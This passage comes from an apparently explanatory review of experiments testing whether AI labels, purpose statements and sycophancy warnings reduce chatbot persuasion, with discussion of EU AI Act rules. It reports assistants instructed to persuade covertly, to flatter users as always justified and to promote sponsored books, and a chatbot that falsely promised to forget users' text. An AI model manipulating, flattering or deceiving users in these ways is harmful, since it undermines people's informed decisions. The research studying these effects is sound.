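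Of those who saw the label, 97.8 per cent remembered it, but it told them something they already knew. In every group, including the one with no notice, 98 to 99 per cent said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Almost 30 per cent of the group with no notice falsely remembered an AI label. The experiment therefore can't show how a label affects someone who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person. Such people are the ones at risk from impersonation and fraud, which Article 50 is also meant to prevent.

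The statement of purpose reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain this through *persuasion knowledge*, people's understanding of when and how others are trying to persuade them. The idea comes from consumer research by Friestad and Wright in the 1990s. People who recognise a persuasion attempt can look for weaknesses in the argument or discount the source. A notice should therefore help most when it reveals an intent people had not already worked out.

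The participants' answers fit this account. On a seven-point scale, their awareness that the chatbot was trying to persuade them averaged about 4.6 without a notice, 4.5 with the label and 5.2 with the statement of purpose. Participants who saw the statement also reported arguing against the chatbot more in their heads. In the transcripts, 15.5 per cent of them disagreed with it at least once, compared with about 7 per cent in each of the other groups. They rated the chatbot as more manipulative and felt colder towards it, but were not significantly angrier. The researchers asked about awareness and counterarguments only after people had given their final opinion, so they cannot prove that these caused the smaller shift.

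About a fifth of the people who saw the statement of purpose did not remember it afterwards. Chance did not decide who remembered, so instead of comparing these people with the rest, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr started from the randomly assigned groups. The share reporting that they had seen such a statement was 77.7 percentage points higher among those who had been shown it than among those who had seen only the label. If the statement affected only people who remembered it, its average effect of 6.66 points (in this slightly different calculation) must have come from them:

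6.66 / 0.777 ≈ 8.6 points.

This estimate would be too high if the statement also influenced people who later forgot it.

The main result also calls for caution. People who have just read that a chatbot is meant to change their opinion may be reluctant to admit that it did, so some of the reduction could be in what they reported rather than what they believed. The statement also combined the goal, the method and the order to conceal, and the order to conceal may have caused much of the reduction. A retailer whose assistant had no such order would show a less alarming notice. However, the effect was consistent across topics, with an estimated reduction on all 60 policies.

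### Warnings about flattery

People can also know what an assistant does and still be influenced by it. To test warning labels, Ibrahim and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They instructed the assistant to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner above the conversation, and a second saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI. The third group's banner added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth group's banner also said that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

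The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any of the outcomes measured. Both warnings about flattery made people trust the assistant's morals less (*d* = 0.16 to 0.18) and its performance less (*d* = 0.11). People also considered it less objective and were less inclined to use it again. But they felt just as understood and cared for, and neither warning significantly changed how strongly they believed they were in the right or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

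Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed how people saw the assistant but did not reliably reduce its influence. This is a fair summary, although their evidence is less decisive than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to treat any benefit below *d* = 0.15 as negligible. The table shows the largest benefit within each confidence interval.

| Warning | Feeling less in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
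|---|---|---|
| May flatter you | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| May flatter you, and this does harm | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Only one of the four figures is below 0.15, so small benefits remain possible in the other three cases. Everyone in the experiment also talked to the flattering assistant, and without a group that used a neutral one, the share of the flattery's influence that a warning might have removed cannot be calculated.

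The result fits psychological research on flattery between people. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Chan and Sengupta, which found that flattery can work on people who recognise it as insincere. They also cite an experiment by Marvel and Ju (2026) in which warnings did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

### The notice experiments side by side

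Two further studies tested whether AI is less persuasive when people think they are dealing with an AI. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) found that labels did not make written messages less persuasive, but it did not test conversations. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) studied conversations in which AI models argued against conspiracy theories. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's summary, these conversations were about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human.

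The table puts these studies beside the earlier ones on writing, shopping and advice.

| The notice revealed | Study and task | Effect on the influence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, policy conversations | Practically none (12.6 points without, 13.1 with) |
| Identity | Ibrahim and colleagues, personal conflicts | No clear change |
| Identity | Cheng and colleagues, personal conflicts | No reduction, though less trust |
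| Identity | Gallegos and colleagues, written messages | No reduction |
| Identity (believed) | Boissin and colleagues, conspiracy theories | Similar for AI and human |
| Sponsorship, with a warning | Salvi and colleagues, book shopping | 61.2% chose a sponsored book without, 55.5% with (not significant) |
| Tendency to slant | Williams-Ceci and colleagues, essay writing | No reduction |
| Tendency to exaggerate | Röttger and colleagues, AI drafts | Writers edited no more often |
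| Tendency to flatter | Ibrahim and colleagues, personal conflicts | No clear change, though less trust |
| Tendency to flatter | Marvel and Ju, political discussions | No reduction in overconfidence |
| Aim and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, policy conversations | Halved (12.6 points without, 6.3 with) |

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* also reported a benefit for people facing an AI that openly argued a political case.

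The studies measured different things, but two of them can be put on a common scale by asking how much of the assistant's influence the notice removed. In the policy conversations, the statement of purpose removed 6.8 of 12.6 points, or about 54 per cent, and the confidence interval implies anything from 35 to 73 per cent. In the book experiment, a fifth of people would have picked a sponsored book by chance, so the persuasive chatbot was responsible for 61.2 − 20 = 41.2 percentage points. The labels and warning removed 5.7 of these:

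5.7 / 41.2 ≈ 0.14, or 14 per cent.

Even at the most favourable end of the interval, the reduction would be about 12 points, or only 30 per cent. These ranges ignore the uncertainty in the totals, but the two notices probably differed in how well they worked.

### Why one notice worked and others did not

A notice can hardly change anything if people already know the information in it. This is probably why identity labels fail in conversations, and it means they will become less useful as people get more used to chatbots. But new information isn't enough to reduce the influence. The warnings about flattery evidently gave people new information, because they lowered trust, and the labels in the book experiment showed shoppers which books were sponsored.

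Timing also does not explain why some disclosures worked and others did not. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed their label and their statement of purpose at the same moments, before and during the conversation, and only one worked. Williams-Ceci suggested that a warning about slanted writing suggestions might need to appear alongside them. But the flattery warnings stayed on the screen for the whole conversation and had no clear effect. This gives reason to doubt that timing would be enough, though nobody has shown this for writing suggestions.

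Specific notices look more promising. "May agree with you" leaves users to work out whether the assistant is flattering them now, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. The statement of purpose named the position that the chatbot was about to defend. However, the book experiment also used specific notices. It labelled individual books and warned people that the chatbot would promote some of them. That warning came close to stating the chatbot's aim, and its apparent failure is the main reason not to assume that revealing an aim always helps.

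The difference may be due to how well people could use the information to judge what the chatbot said. Someone who learns that a chatbot is arguing for a flat tax can compare its argument with their own values and what they have read elsewhere. A shopper who learns that a novel is sponsored has little to check the chatbot's praise against, since they haven't read the novel or the alternatives, and the chatbot also described the alternatives. Shoppers may also have cared little which book they got. If the first explanation is right, telling the poor sleeper the chatbot's aim would protect them better on a subject they know something about, such as their own coffee drinking, than on which of two kinds of foam is better.

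Relatedly, notices may reduce influence that works through people's reasoning but not influence that works through their feelings. The statement of purpose made people argue back. The warnings about flattery did not change people's feeling of being understood, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work largely through that feeling. Marvel and Ju's result also fits this explanation, because flattery still influenced people after a warning even in political discussions, where they had arguments to examine.

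These explanations are hard to separate because the two main experiments differed in both the notice and the kind of influence. Researchers could help separate them by showing users of a flattering assistant the blunter kind of notice, which would quote the assistant's instruction to treat the user's conduct as justified whatever they had done. If people then became more willing to apologise, the earlier warnings probably failed because they were vague. If they did not, the explanation based on feeling would be more plausible.

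### Notices about what happens to the data

None of the notices in the table concerned personal data. Notices about data use should be judged by a different outcome. They succeed if people reveal what they would be content to have revealed once they understood how the company would use it. Such a notice might lead people to tell the assistant less, or more if the rules on data use turned out to be strict.

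Some experiments on self-disclosure offer indirect evidence about the effect of notices. In Zhan and colleagues' study, far fewer people gave personal data on a form than in conversation, perhaps partly because the form made the request obvious, as a good notice would. Reassuring notices can mislead, however. Some people felt more comfortable when Cox and colleagues' chatbot promised to forget what they wrote, although the software kept the text.

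A proper test would randomly assign some users to see a notice when they mention something personal, such as "I will remember this, and it may affect the offers you see". Researchers could then count what people revealed afterwards and later ask them what they thought the assistant knew. The count alone would not be enough, because a notice that scared someone seeking sleep advice out of mentioning their shift work would lower the count but make the advice worse. Even a clear notice about storage would not tell users what the assistant can infer.

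### Objections to relying on notices

People stop noticing messages that they see constantly. The European Commission acknowledges this "banner blindness" and advises companies to fit notices to the context, though it also wants reminders where the risk is greater. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that a statement of purpose could also become less effective with repeated exposure. Their participants saw the statement once and had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds, yet a fifth did not remember it. Ordinary users could see it every day and dismiss it within a second.

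Notices also depend on the honesty of whoever writes them. The mattress retailer could describe its assistant's purpose as "helping you sleep better", which is true but incomplete. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that statements of purpose should be legally binding and open to audit. Quoting the assistant's instructions, as they did, would make a false statement easier to expose, since an inspector could compare the quotation with the system prompt. But that comparison works only for aims that somebody has written down. When GPT-4o wrote historical summaries that leaned to one side, or an assistant learned from users' ratings to flatter them, there was no instruction to quote. A company could truthfully state that it had given the assistant no hidden aim and still leave the user worse informed than if there had been no notice.

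A more awkward objection is that notices also weaken persuasion that people would welcome. Participants who saw the statement of purpose considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, though the chatbot had used the same instructions with everyone. If a public health service told users that its assistant had instructions to steer them to a doctor, some might mistake good advice for a trick, ignore it and stay ill. Some of the 6.3-point shift that disappeared in the experiment may have been a sound response to evidence.

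This affects how to word the notice, but does not justify keeping the aim secret. Saying plainly that the service recommends a doctor to everyone with lasting insomnia would probably cause less suspicion than quoting an order to persuade. A good notice should make people resist advice from a mattress shop but not from a health service, and researchers could test whether the plainer wording still does this.

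Ibrahim and colleagues worry most about false confidence. Someone who has read that an assistant may flatter them, and trusts it a little less, may feel protected while it influences them as much as before. They mention evidence that feeling they understand a system can make people rely on it more. Notices may also give companies false confidence. The Commission stresses that meeting the duties in Article 50 does not make an AI system lawful in other respects, so a label would not be a defence if an assistant manipulated its users.

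A notice can also help in ways that these experiments did not measure. Participants in the policy study had to complete at least two rounds of conversation. Outside the study, someone who learns that a chatbot is run for a campaign or a mattress shop can close the window and ask elsewhere. Notices may protect people more by helping them choose where to ask than by helping them resist influence once a conversation has begun.

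### Changing the assistant instead

The alternative to telling users about the influence is to remove its cause. The book experiment allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. Labels and a warning removed about 14 per cent of the persuasive chatbot's influence. Having the chatbot describe every book neutrally, while still showing the sponsored ones first, removed 34.4 of the 41.2 points, or about 83 per cent. A short instruction to the assistant also removed nearly all of the extra exposure caused by memory, and required nothing of the user.

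To reduce sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues propose assistants that present several points of view, or that ask questions to help people think through their situation before offering an opinion. They did not test these ideas, and some users might still prefer an assistant that flatters them.

Changing the assistant's behaviour also has drawbacks. Somebody has to decide what counts as a neutral description or a fair selection of facts, which is harder for tax policy than for e-books. A company that profits from persuasion has less reason to give it up than to add a label. Users who receive a toned-down answer also know no more about its aim than before. A notice that states the aim leaves the decision to the user, which matters to anyone who thinks hidden influence is wrong because it takes that decision away.

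The two approaches can be combined, and the law already restricts behaviour to some extent. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make informed decisions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only when several conditions are met together, including a causal link between the technique and its effect. The harm must also be significant, and buying an unnecessary mattress might not qualify. The ban became enforceable on 2 August 2025, but about six months later no authority had announced any action under Article 5, according to another piece in the same series.

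An assistant that quietly favours one shop's mattresses could therefore comply with Article 50 by announcing that it is an AI and cause too little harm for Article 5 to apply. Consumer law might still cover this if a regulator could see the system prompt and show that the hidden preference changed what people bought.
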